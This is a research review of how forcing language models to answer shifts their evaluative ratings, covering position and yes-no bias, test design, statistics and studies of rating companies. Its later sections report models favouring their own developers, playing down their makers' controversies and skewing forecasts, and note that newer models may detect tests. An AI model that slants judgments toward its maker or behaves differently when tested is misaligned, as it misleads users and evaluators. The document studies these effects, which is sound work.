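A model can also give regular answers without using any description of a person. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and they chose "serendipity" 41% of the time, which doesn't show that they have a high opinion of serendipity. Crow Tech, a small company, collected 48,316 forced choices between pairs of ordinary words from 42 models and reported that the order of the words, the words themselves and the surrounding sentences all affected the choice. The report is unreviewed, but its conclusion is modest, since Crow Tech explicitly denies that such choices are evidence of belief.

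A model's habit of giving the same answer matters more when it resembles a judgment. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referenda. Two voted no on 83–94% of them, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If Barmettler had used only progressive proposals, both models would have looked conservative. Similarly, a model that tends to answer no might look harsh when asked "Is this company ethical?" and lenient when asked "Is this company unethical?"

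In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) also attributes a lean towards yes or no on moral questions to how the question is asked rather than to a change in the model's moral views.

Models can also show position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the list. The bias has no single direction, so researchers can't simply correct for it. According to *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models increasingly favour the early options as a list gets longer. Some of the bias may come from the options' labels rather than their positions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which removing the letters A, B, C and D reduced the imbalance much more than moving them around.

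At least on factual questions, position bias is smaller in larger models, and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduces it in almost all models (*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, 2026). But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position matters mostly when two options are close in value. Many evaluative questions that models decline may involve such close options, so position bias could be strongest on the questions where researchers have to instruct the model to choose.

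A model can give unreliable answers even when it has a neutral option. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, asked models about issues on which reasonable people disagree, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. The models answered on a five-point scale between two opposing stances, with indifference in the middle. They rarely gave neutral answers, and when they took a stance they agreed with one another remarkably often, but their answers were often incoherent.

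This seems surprising given the high neutrality rates in *Mind the Gap*. Part of the reason may be that models are more willing to answer "Depends", which leaves the verdict open, than to choose a middle point, which states that they have no preference. The two studies also covered different topics, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

Nikolaev's scale has no natural order, because support for nuclear power can go at either end. A model that tended to pick the last option would support nuclear power in one version of the question and oppose it in the other. Anyone who saw only one version would mistake that preference for an opinion on nuclear power.

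Researchers still disagree about which way forcing a choice shifts models' answers overall. In Didenko and colleagues' review, one group found that models' survey answers become nearly random after correction for answer order and labels. Another found that cultural differences grow stronger when models can answer freely, and a third found fairly consistent answers across formats. Didenko and colleagues also tested 20 models on scenarios with two legitimate courses of action. Changing the role, topic, language or randomness setting left the models' ranking roughly the same but could shift their scores by more than 20% of the scale. This matters for measuring a harshness gap because the gap is a difference in scores, which were less stable than the ranking.

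### How swapping the options can hide a bias

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the question in both orders and average the answers. Suppose a researcher asks which of two supermarkets is more ethical, 20 times with X as option A and 20 times with X as option B. Three quite different models could give these results:

| Model | X is A, Y is B | Y is A, X is B | Average share choosing X |
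|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers X | A 20 times | B 20 times | 100% |
| Always answers B | B 20 times | B 20 times | 50% |
| Has no preference | A and B about 10 times each | A and B about 10 times each | About 50% |

If the question were asked only in the first order, the model that always answers B would appear to prefer Y every time. Averaging over both orders corrects this, but the model can then be mistaken for one that compared the two supermarkets and found them equal.

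Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that current models can pick the same letter whichever option it labels. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible options, and asked for a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, half of them with the order reversed. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in both orders, so it chose each side exactly 50% of the time. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5, changed its letter when the order was reversed and chose the same side 93% of the time.

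The researchers used a common measure of how firmly each model commits to a side, which is the average of 2 × |*P* − 0.5| over all the dilemmas, where *P* is the share of replies that choose a given side. The score is 1 if the model always takes the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. Opus scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, which would normally suggest that both were rather neutral.

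On 11 of the 18 dilemmas, Opus's most frequent letter stayed the same when the options swapped places. DeepSeek's stayed the same on all 18, and Claude Sonnet 5's on nine. This would happen by chance on about a third of the dilemmas for an indifferent model, so the Opus and DeepSeek results are unlikely to be luck, but Sonnet's nine were too few to rule out chance. On the seven dilemmas where Opus followed the content of the options, its commitment score was 0.62, so its low overall score came largely from the other eleven.

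The letter habit weakened when the researchers changed how they accessed the models. They first used Anthropic's subscription client, which adds its own instructions, then the raw API, which sends text to the model without those instructions, and finally the API with reasoning turned on. Across these three setups, the share of dilemmas that Opus answered by letter fell from 61% to 39% to 22%, and its commitment score went from 0.34 to 0.66 to 0.64. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 when it could reason. Won and colleagues claim only that the low scores can't show neutrality, not that the higher ones are the models' true values.

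Their check requires keeping the results for each order separate. In the phone-case study, Ren and colleagues similarly measured the change within each order before averaging, so that a shift towards tangerine in one order couldn't cancel a shift towards pewter in the other.

### What the system prompt adds

In the same study, the refusal rate under a forcing instruction depended on the model and how it was accessed. Through the raw API, Opus refused to give a letter in 74 of 720 attempts. It replied that a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation, or that it wasn't entitled to decide. It never refused through the subscription client, and the other three Anthropic models never refused through either route.

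The client and the raw API differ in several ways, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They used the raw API throughout and, for one half of the comparison, added a system prompt like those developers write for AI agents. Opus refused 85 times out of 720 without the system prompt and never with it. Both halves included the same demand for a single-letter answer, so the system prompt acted as a further forcing instruction, even though the user would see the same question.

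The system prompt also changed which side the models chose. The share of replies taking a given side moved by an average of 0.170 for Opus and 0.126 for Sonnet 5. Some of this is sampling noise, since 40 replies per dilemma leave a standard error of up to 0.08 in each share. Sonnet hadn't refused any of the questions without the system prompt, so its change can't have come from replies that would otherwise have been refusals. For Opus, the change combines such replies with shifts in the answers it was already giving.

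Other system prompts have had different effects. Models often declined to give an opinion even when the Oversight Board's prompt told them to follow the user exactly. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of the 16 values in the system prompt and had it work through the dilemmas again. The models' choices often matched their rankings less well than before, and the Claude models' choices consistently did.

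The language of the question can matter as much as the system prompt. On the referenda in Barmettler's study, GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers across Switzerland's four national languages 98% of the time, while a Mistral model did so only 50% of the time. Won and colleagues found that when reasoning was available to Opus, it used it in 562 of 720 attempts in English but only 150 of 717 in Korean.

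These conditions are easy to miss because they often depend on the software a researcher uses. When Won's team switched from the subscription client to the raw API, Opus's most frequent choice changed on four of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.5's answers hardly changed between OpenAI's client and the raw API, but a third client shifted them by about 0.25. A researcher who used only Anthropic's client would have recorded 720 definite choices from Opus and seen no sign that it sometimes objects to choosing.

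## How is a matched forced and unforced test built and analysed?

In a matched test, researchers ask a model the same evaluative question many times, with and without an instruction that it must answer, and compare the ratings. No published study appears to have run the full test on companies and public figures. But researchers have tried most of its parts on other subjects, and their results show where such a test is likely to go wrong.

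### Writing the two versions

Röttger and colleagues built their political prompts from up to four parts: a question asking for the model's opinion, a proposition, the answer options and a forcing instruction, so they could remove the forcing instruction without changing anything else. A test of companies can use the same template. The researcher asks "How ethical is this supermarket chain, on a scale from 1 to 10?", names the chain and explains that 10 is the most ethical. The unforced version ends there, and the forced version adds "Reply only with a number from 1 to 10."

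Even this pair isn't perfectly matched. Besides removing the option to decline, the added line stops the model from discussing wages and suppliers before it settles on a number, and that discussion might have changed the number. A tighter pair would be "Reply only with a number from 1 to 10, or with 'no rating'" and "Reply only with a number from 1 to 10." Both versions require a short reply, and they differ only in whether the model can decline. However, the first version draws attention to that option, so the model may decline more often than it would with an ordinary user.

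A researcher with the resources should run the open question as well as the tighter pair. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) similarly compared unforced, semi-forced and forced prompts. On a task about offensiveness, models tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't force an answer. With the unforced prompt, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 40% of the time. The prompts made little or no difference on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

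Small differences in wording can ruin a comparison like this. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, studied whether models that grade other models' work give the same verdict when the instructions are reworded. They withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark, partly because one template reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every model look less consistent than it was. The new version automatically checks that both wordings in a pair ask for the same set of answers and that each answer means the same thing in both. A test of companies would have a similar flaw if the forced version left out which end of the scale is good.

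### Sampling and recording the replies

A model can decline a question on one attempt and answer it on the next, so the researcher sends each version many times, each time in a new conversation. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero, so that each prompt produced the same reply every time. That setting would not work for a matched test, because a model would then either always or never decline a given question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

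The unforced version needs more replies than the forced one to produce the same number of ratings. Marcuzzi and colleagues collected 25 replies to each of their prompts. If a model declines a question 90% of the time, 25 unforced replies would contain only two or three ratings, while 25 forced replies could contain 25. Getting ten ratings would take about 100 unforced replies.

Researchers also need to sort replies without a rating by type. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 possible events, such as being shut down or losing their memory, through five different prompt formats. Hung sorted the replies into valid answers, deflections, hedges, refusals and malformed output. Claude Opus 4.8 gave valid answers 63.3% of the time and refused 18.4% of the time. Hermes, a version of Llama trained by Nous Research, gave valid answers 37.1%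 of the time and refused 1.3% of the time. Most of its other replies were malformed, and about a third of all its replies hit the length limit. A researcher who counted every reply without a valid answer as declining would conclude that Hermes was much more reluctant to answer than Claude.

A valid number can also be uninformative. In one of Hung's formats, Claude had to state how much of one outcome it would trade for another, and it answered exactly zero on every item that could be scored. Similarly, a model that rates every company 5 when forced to answer has followed the instruction, but its ratings don't distinguish between the companies.

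As in the two-channel audit, each reply therefore needs separate entries for whether the model declined and what rating it gave. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that an image can't answer, also counts changes both from refusing to answering and from answering to refusing. Both counts are needed because pressing a model to answer can make it refuse, as when the Llama 2 models stopped answering after Röttger's team mentioned a dying grandmother. If ten questions move each way, the overall refusal rate stays the same despite twenty changes.

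The entry for declining is probably harder to get right. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) let models state their decisions on moral dilemmas in free text and had two other models from different families classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and all 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to a side at all.

### Comparing each question with itself

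Forcing can lower an overall average just by adding subjects, as in the example of the hundred companies and politicians. The average can also fall when the model already rates every company some of the time. Suppose it always gives supermarket X an 8, but declines 80% of requests to rate supermarket Y and gives it a 4 the rest of the time. Suppose also that forcing doesn't change either rating.

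If the researcher sends 100 requests about each supermarket and pools the replies, the unforced average is 7.3, because it includes 100 ratings of X and only 20 of Y. The forced average is 6.

To avoid this, the researcher subtracts the mean unforced rating from the mean forced rating for each question, then averages the differences across questions. If the model never answers a question freely, the harshness gap for that question cannot be calculated, so its forced ratings belong in a separate row. Leaving such questions out can distort the comparison. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of models' answers to a European values survey, kept only the questions that all its models had answered. This makes the models comparable, but limits the comparison to questions that even the most reticent model answered.

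Comparing within questions also gives a more precise result. If *g*<sub>i</sub> is the gap for question *i* and *ḡ* is the average of *n* gaps, the standard error of that average is:

SE = √[ Σ(*g*<sub>i</sub> − *ḡ*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ]

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works equally well for two versions of a prompt. Suppose three companies have unforced ratings of 8, 6 and 3 and forced ratings of 7.5, 5.4 and 2.5. The gaps are −0.5, −0.6 and −0.5, which average −0.53 with a standard error of 0.03. Treating the two sets of ratings as unrelated would raise the standard error to about 2, because the companies' ratings differ so much.

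### Separating the missing exit from a request for bluntness

Many forcing instructions also change the tone of the request. One of Finke and Casper's templates includes the line "Take a single reasonable position, don't hedge", which rules out a neutral reply and also calls for directness. If ratings fall after such an instruction, either could be the cause.

A two-by-two design separates the effect of forcing an answer from the effect of asking for bluntness. The researcher writes four versions of each question, which differ in whether the model may decline and whether the prompt asks it to be blunt. The table shows invented average ratings for companies that the model rates every time under all four versions.

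| | No request for bluntness | "Be blunt" |
|---|---|---|
| May decline | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Must give a rating | 6.3 | 5.6 |

In this example, removing the option to decline lowers the average rating by 0.1, and asking for bluntness lowers it by another 0.7. A researcher who compared only the 6.4 with the 5.6 would find a drop of 0.8 and might attribute all of it to forcing.

The two changes can also interact. If the bottom-right figure were 5.0, removing the exit would lower ratings by 0.1 without the request for bluntness and by 0.7 with it. The researcher should report both effects, because their average would describe neither situation.

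A second table should show the share of requests the model declines, because asking it to be blunt might lead it to rate more companies even when it is allowed to decline. Those extra ratings would be voluntary. "Be candid, whether your view is favourable or unfavourable" is less likely to suggest a low rating than a request to be blunt, because people often use "blunt" for criticism.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) varies candour while holding opinion fixed. It describes social situations to a model, such as a baker asking for an opinion of a cake. The prompt states how many stars the speaker privately gives the cake, and the model picks what the speaker says. Some prompts tell the model to be informative rather than kind, some to make the listener feel good, and others to balance the two. Because the private opinion is fixed, a harsher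 remark can only reflect a different way of speaking. A test of real companies can't fix the opinion this way, because nobody can write the model's private rating into the prompt.

Huang used crossed designs, varying the question and the order of the options independently, to separate two possible causes of the yes-no bias. Changing "Do you approve?" to "Do you oppose?" can move a model's answer because the model tends to choose the word "no" or because it tends to choose whichever option comes last. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the combined effect was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The tendency to choose "no" accounted for −0.70 and the tendency to choose the last option for −0.21.

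A small combined effect can be misleading too. GPT-5.6 Luna had a combined effect of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied the labels as well, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A harshness gap near zero could also result from two effects that cancel out. For example, an instruction might make ratings harsher by removing the option to refuse and milder by demanding a bare number.

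### Controls

A model that must give a number may tend to give low ones whatever the question. To check for this, researchers can ask half the questions on a reversed scale, where 1 is the most ethical, and convert each reversed score *x* to 11 − *x*. If the model writes 4 on both scales, the comparable scores are 4 and 7, which shows that it repeated the digit regardless of the scale's direction. Researchers should look at the two scales separately before averaging them because, as with position bias, the average can hide the effect.

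Reversing the scale is a concern with current practice. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested whether models give the same text equivalent scores on different numerical scales. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive to the choice of scale, particularly to whether it included negative numbers. More reasoning could reduce this sensitivity in open models.

Studies disagree on how stable ratings are. Huang had models rate each side of a dilemma under 24 conditions that varied the scale's range, direction and wording. Estimates of a model's position typically differed by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, while some effects on yes-or-no answers were several times larger. But Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rating how well a summary holds together from 1 to 5 was the least stable of their four tasks when they reworded the instructions, even after they reduced the scale to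 two categories. Researchers therefore need to measure how stable ratings of companies are rather than assume they are stable.

To separate the effect of wording from random noise, a researcher can use Bellibatlu's method of asking for each judgment four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. Disagreement between identical prompts is noise, and any extra disagreement between the two wordings is the effect of rewording. The method fails when a model often contradicts itself on the same prompt, because rewording can't add much more disagreement and the model looks unaffected by it. Bellibatlu's team therefore doesn't interpret results where a model gives the same answer to the same prompt less than 90% of the time.

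Using several forcing wordings is likely to help more than repeating one wording many times. Hung estimated how much of the variation in a model's preferences a fresh set of prompts and repeats would reproduce. With five formats and five repeats, the estimate was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, and doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Hung's formats differ from each other more than two versions of "you must choose" would, so adding wordings might help less here. The study was also done in a short research sprint, and its main analysis left out three of the eight models because too many of their scores were missing.

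To isolate the effect of a company's name, the researcher can write one paragraph about a chain's wages and fines and present it in separate conversations under the names of two real chains. The facts are identical, so any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the names. If forcing an answer lowers the rating by the same amount under both names, the change has little to do with which company is named.

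The test can also include invented companies. A model can't have learned anything about a supermarket chain that doesn't exist, so its forced rating of one shows what it writes when it has no information. If it gives real and invented supermarkets about the same forced rating, a low score for a real one is hard to interpret as a judgement of that company. Names such as "Honest Harvest" have pleasant associations that could raise the rating, so the researcher should use many different names.

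The analysis also needs testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that used a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so the true difference is zero, and positive controls, where the effect is already known. For the null test, the researcher could split the unforced replies at random and calculate the difference between the halves. For a positive control, a system prompt could tell the model to subtract one point whenever the user demands a number, and the analysis should then find a shift of about −1.

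Some statistics are well above zero even when there is no effect. Hung's main result was that 87.6% of the variation specific to a model depended on the prompt format. In 200 simulated studies where the format had no effect, the same calculation gave 27.8% on average. The real figure is far higher, but without the simulations readers could not judge a result of, say, 30%.

The remaining control is an explicit "prefer not to answer" option, which is different from the middle of the scale. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people chose middle options because they held a moderate view, were undecided or didn't want to reveal their attitude. A 5 out of 10 from a model could be equally ambiguous. The researcher should also vary the option's position. Marcuzzi's team always put it last, so their results can't separate abstention from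 a tendency to pick whichever option is third.

### Calculating the missing ratings

Even a well-controlled test does not explain why forced and unforced ratings differ in harshness. The forced ratings include some the model would have given anyway and some it would have declined to give, and the forcing instruction may also have shifted all of them.

For a single question, let:

- *d* be the share of unforced requests that the model declines
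- *u* be the mean unforced rating
- *f* be the mean forced rating
- *h* be the mean rating on the draws that the model would have declined, before any shift
- *s* be a uniform shift that the instruction adds to every rating.

If the model always answers when forced, a share 1 − *d* of the forced ratings would have come anyway, and these average *u* + *s*. The other ratings average *h* + *s*. The forced mean is therefore:

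*f* = (1 − *d*)(*u* + *s*) + *d*(*h* + *s*) = (1 − *d*)*u* + *dh* + *s*

Solving for *h* gives:

*h* = (*f* − *s* − (1 − *d*)*u*) / *d*

Subtracting *u* from both sides of the first equation gives the harshness gap:

*f* − *u* = *d*(*h* − *u*) + *s*

The *d*(*h* − *u*) part of the gap comes from adding ratings the model would have withheld, and the *s* part comes from the instruction.

Take an illustrative question on a scale from 1 to 10. The model declines 60% of the time (*d* = 0.6), its unforced ratings average 6.0 and its forced ratings average 4.8. The harshness gap is −1.2. The value of *h* depends on how large a shift the researcher assumes:

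| Assumed shift *s* | Mean withheld rating *h* | Gap from withheld ratings | Gap from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | −1.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | About 4.8 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| −1.2 | 6.0 | 0 | −1.2 |

In the first row, the withheld ratings are two points lower than the ones the model gave freely. In the last row, they are the same, and the instruction accounts for the whole gap. All three rows fit the data equally well, as does a shift of −2, which would make *h* about 7.3. In that case, the model would have been declining when its rating was high, even though its forced ratings look harsh.

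The limits of the scale don't narrow the estimate much, because *h* can be anywhere from 1 to 10, which allows *s* to be anywhere from −3.6 to 1.8. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) addresses a related problem, where the data from a panel of models allow a range of answers instead of a single one. It uses outside calibration to narrow the range, and a matched test needs something similar. If other evidence showed that *s* was between −0.8 and −0.2, *h* would be between about 4.3 and 5.3.

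The formula is least reliable for questions the model rarely declines, because it divides any error in *s* by *d*. An error of 0.1 in *s* moves *h* by about 0.17 when *d* is 0.6, but by 1 point when *d* is 0.1. If the model always declines, the formula reduces to *h* = *f* − *s*, and there are no unforced ratings, so there is no *u* to compare *h* with.

It also assumes that forcing always gets an answer, which isn't true of every model. The models in the Oversight Board's study still declined 41% of requests for a yes-or-no opinion. If 10% of the forced replies in the example had no rating and the rest averaged 4.8, the missing ratings could have been anything from 1 to 10. The full forced mean would then be between 4.4 and 5.3. With no shift, *h* would be between 3.4 and 4.9 rather than exactly 4.0.

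### Estimating the shift

Questions that the model always answers give an estimate of *s*. For these questions, *d* is zero and the equation for the forced mean becomes *f* = *u* + *s*, so the harshness gap equals the shift. Suppose the model rates 50 other supermarkets every time without being forced, and its average falls from 6.4 to 5.9 under the forcing instruction. The estimated shift is −0.5, which corresponds to the middle row of the table and a withheld rating of about 4.8.

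This works only if the instruction shifts answers to declined questions by the same amount as answers to always-answered ones, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Huang found that a question's wording mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. When the model strongly favoured one side, its answers were already so one-sided that the wording could hardly change them. If models answer without being forced mainly when they already favour one side, the always-answered questions will understate the shift on the declined ones.

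In the example, suppose the instruction lowers the ratings the model would have given anyway by 0.5 and the ones it would have withheld by 1.2. The withheld ratings would then average about 5.5 before the shift, but the standard calculation would put them at 4.8, making them seem about 0.7 points harsher than they were.

Marcuzzi's gender results with and without the "prefer not to answer" option are a rough example of this comparison. On StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, models used the option less than 20% of the time. For nine of the ten models, the imbalance in definite choices differed by less than 3.5 percentage points between the two versions, so removing the option seems to have had little effect there.

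On BBQ, a benchmark in which the text doesn't support either answer, models declined to answer at least 80% of the time when they had the option. For nine of the ten models, the imbalance was at least five points smaller with the option than without it. Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the option's overall effect as marginal, although they mention BBQ as a case where it reduced the imbalance. Two explanations for the BBQ result fit the formula. Models may have leaned more heavily towards one side on the questions they declined, or forcing may have produced a larger shift on questions where they were reluctant to choose.

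A researcher can partly check the assumption by grouping companies by how often the model declines to rate them. If the gap is about −0.5 for companies it never declines, and still about −0.5 for those it declines 5% or 10% of the time, the shift is at least stable over that range, though it could still differ at 60%. If the gap grows steadily with *d*, the withheld ratings may be lower or the shift may be larger, and the researcher can't separate these two effects using the ratings alone.

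To extend the check, the researcher could describe fictional supermarkets whose records resemble those of the chains the model declines to rate, in enough detail that the model always rates them. The shift in their ratings when an answer is forced would be a closer guide to the shift for the real chains, although the model may still treat a fictional company differently from a real one that could sue.

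### Calculating the uncertainty

Suppose a researcher collects 20 forced and 20 unforced ratings of each of 50 companies. That gives 1,000 pairs of ratings, but they aren't independent, because the 20 pairs for each company share the same subject and wording. If the company-level gaps have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average gap is 2/√50, or 0.28, and the 95% interval extends about 0.55 on either side of the average. Treating every pair as independent, with a standard deviation of 2.5 for individual pairs, would shrink that distance to about 0.15.

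This mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* cites research by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Huang's study shows that collecting extra replies can help very little. Huang made 1.35 million requests, but each comparison included at most 18 dilemmas, and Huang calculated the intervals by resampling dilemmas.

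That procedure is a bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error of *h*. The researcher draws 50 companies at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each company drawn, the researcher includes all its replies, forced and unforced. The researcher then recalculates the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Kashif and colleagues did this 10,000 times in their study of refusals, resampling prompts within each nationality and keeping all the replies to a prompt together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers the same method.

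If a matched test has several questions about each company, the researcher should resample companies, since a model's answers about one company's wages and its environmental record are probably related. The researcher also needs to resample the companies used to estimate the shift, *s*, each time. Otherwise the interval for *h* will be too narrow, because it will leave out the uncertainty in *s*.

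Even a correct interval accounts only for sampling error. If forcing shifts ratings more on questions the model declined than on those it answered, adding companies to the test will narrow the interval around the wrong value of *h*.

### Modelling avoidance and direction separately

Wachter and colleagues instead used item response theory, a method psychologists use to analyse exams and questionnaires. It treats each answer as the result of both a trait of the respondent and properties of the question, so it doesn't assume that all questions are equally informative. The researchers wrote 105 political statements and collected 105 open-ended replies to each from six models. Two were the ordinary ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, and the other four were copies of these that the researchers had trained to give liberal or conservative answers.

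A seventh model sorted the replies into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". The last label was not among the options given to the other models.

The analysis has two stages. The first considers only whether the model avoided the statement. The chance of avoiding statement *i* is:

P(avoid) = exp(*α*<sub>i</sub>(*θ* − *β*<sub>i</sub>)) / [1 + exp(*α*<sub>i</sub>(*θ* − *β*<sub>i</sub>))]

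Here *θ* is the model's general tendency to avoid, *β*<sub>i</sub> is the level of that tendency at which a model avoids the statement half the time, and *α*<sub>i</sub> measures how sharply the statement separates avoidant models from the rest. If *α*<sub>i</sub> and *θ* are both 1, the model avoids a statement with *β*<sub>i</sub> = 0 about 73% of the time and one with *β*<sub>i</sub> = 2 about 27% of the time. The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint because the formula could then give negative probabilities.

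The second stage leaves out the avoided replies and uses a separate *θ* to estimate how far left or right the remaining answers lean. It treats each step between neighbouring answers separately, so the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" can differ from the distance from "agree" to "disagree", and both can vary by statement.

ChatGPT avoided a stance in 92.55% of its replies and Llama in 55.02%. The rates for the politically trained copies ranged from 0.42% to 12.56%. In the second stage, the two ordinary models scored between their liberal and conservative copies. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models mostly avoid taking sides and are less biased than earlier studies had claimed.

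The first conclusion has much better support than the second. Only about 820 of ChatGPT's 11,025 replies reached the second stage, and they came from the statements it answered most often. The analysis also treats repeated replies as separate respondents, although there were only six models. Wachter and colleagues call the work a pilot study, and both of its base models are now old and weak.

The first stage estimates something like the matched test's *d*, and the second something like its *u*. Neither stage gives any information about *f* or *h*, because the study had no forced version, and the second stage can't be used to tell whether the avoided replies would have leaned differently. A researcher could add forced replies to the second stage, along with a term for the effect of the forcing instruction. That term would correspond to *s*, and the researcher would again have to assume that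 it was the same for the statements a model avoids as for those it answers.

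## Are forced ratings of companies and people harsher?

No research paper seems to report a matched test of companies or public figures, although a developer's technical report or a forum post could contain one. The nearest studies either force every answer or mix forced and unforced questions that also differ in other ways, so they can show whether forced ratings are harsh, but not whether they are harsher than the ratings the same model would give freely. The forced ratings in these studies mostly aren't harsh. Some models defended their makers when told not to hedge, and one model gave almost no chief executive the lowest mark.

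### How models discuss their makers' controversies

In the most relevant study of companies, Finke and Casper looked for own-company partiality, where a model treats its developer more favourably than other companies. They searched two years of New York Times articles and popular links on Hacker News, a technology forum, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview score the stories for relevance, controversy and reputational risk. They then removed duplicates, asked four experts in AI policy and journalism what was missing, and added stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had little coverage. The final set contained 206 negative stories about seven companies.

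Three models from each company, 21 in all, discussed the stories in reply to 25 prompt templates. Some templates ask whether an article is accurate or how it reflects on the chief executive, and others ask for advice. Each model received as many prompts about its own maker as about the other companies.

One of the 21 models, sometimes the same one that wrote the reply, graded each reply from 1 to 5 for content (the position the reply took), language (its tone towards the company) and completeness (whether it left out damaging facts). Higher grades on all three mean the reply was more favourable to the company, and the reply's score is the average of the three grades.

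Raw averages would be misleading because some stories are more damaging than others and some judges are stricter. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

score = overall mean + model + story + judge + template + *θ* × *own* + error

Each named term adjusts for that model, story, judge or template. The variable *own* is ½ if the story is about the model's maker and −½ if it isn't, so *θ* measures the extra favour that a company's models show their maker. A *θ* of 1 would mean the models were as favourable as possible to their maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

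| Company | Partiality (*θ*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effects for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are very unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the data a million times, they almost never got effects as large. There was no clear effect for the other three companies.

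The ends of the grading scale are four points apart, so xAI's 0.148 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point and OpenAI's 0.036 to about 0.14. Finke and Casper argue that such figures understate the partiality, since no usable model could come near a *θ* of 1. Partiality also varied within companies, from 0.133 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.048 for the newer V4 Pro, for example. At all four companies with an effect, the newest models were the least partial. This could be a real improvement, a coincidence or a sign that newer models are better at detecting tests.

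The judging models showed no detectable favouritism towards their own makers. But some of Anthropic's result may come from doubt that the stories were real rather than from a kinder verdict. A keyword search for such doubts flagged 22% of the Claude models' replies about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. Many of the stories broke after the models' training data ended, which might explain the doubts, but allowing for this only changed the estimate from 0.047 to 0.045.

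Claude's partiality also appears when the user asks for a number. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user ask how likely the "AI bubble" is to pop while mentioning a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The user asked for a forecast rather than a judgment of worth, and the researchers warn against using the results to rank models because they developed most of their tests on Claude models first.

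### When the prompt forbids hedging

Six of Finke and Casper's templates require a single position. A user might ask whether to boycott the company or quit a job there, or whether it should change its leadership, and add "Commit to one answer" or a similar line. If models were leaving out harsh judgments of their makers, these templates should help reveal them.

Yet the paper's four main examples of models playing down their makers' controversies all come from these templates. One story reported that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 told the user that they didn't need to change how they dealt with xAI because of this. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar advice about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. GPT-5.5 advised against boycotting OpenAI over a report that one of its models had made up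 applicants' grades. DeepSeek V4 Pro argued that OpenAI's accusation of improper data harvesting was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more.

These replies show that a forcing instruction doesn't always produce a harsh answer, but they aren't evidence that it usually produces a kind one, because the researchers picked extreme examples. For the newest model from each of the four companies, they chose the reply about its maker that was most favourable relative to their equation's prediction.

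Templates that forbid hedging probably produce extreme replies in either direction more often. On most templates, a mixed reply gets a 3 for content, so a model that has to pick a side is more likely to get a 1 or a 5. The harshest replies, which the paper doesn't print, may well come from the same six templates. Forcing models to pick a side could therefore spread the verdicts out without changing their average.

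Refusals were rare and appeared only in Anthropic's models. In most of them, the model discussed the story but wouldn't commit to one side. When asked about boycotting Anthropic, Opus 4.7 once declined, saying it had "an obvious conflict of interest". The grading rules have no category for declining, so a judge has to give such a reply a number. For the boycott question, the closest description is "a mixed response", which scores 3. A refusal to judge Anthropic can therefore get the same content grade as a moderate judgment of it.

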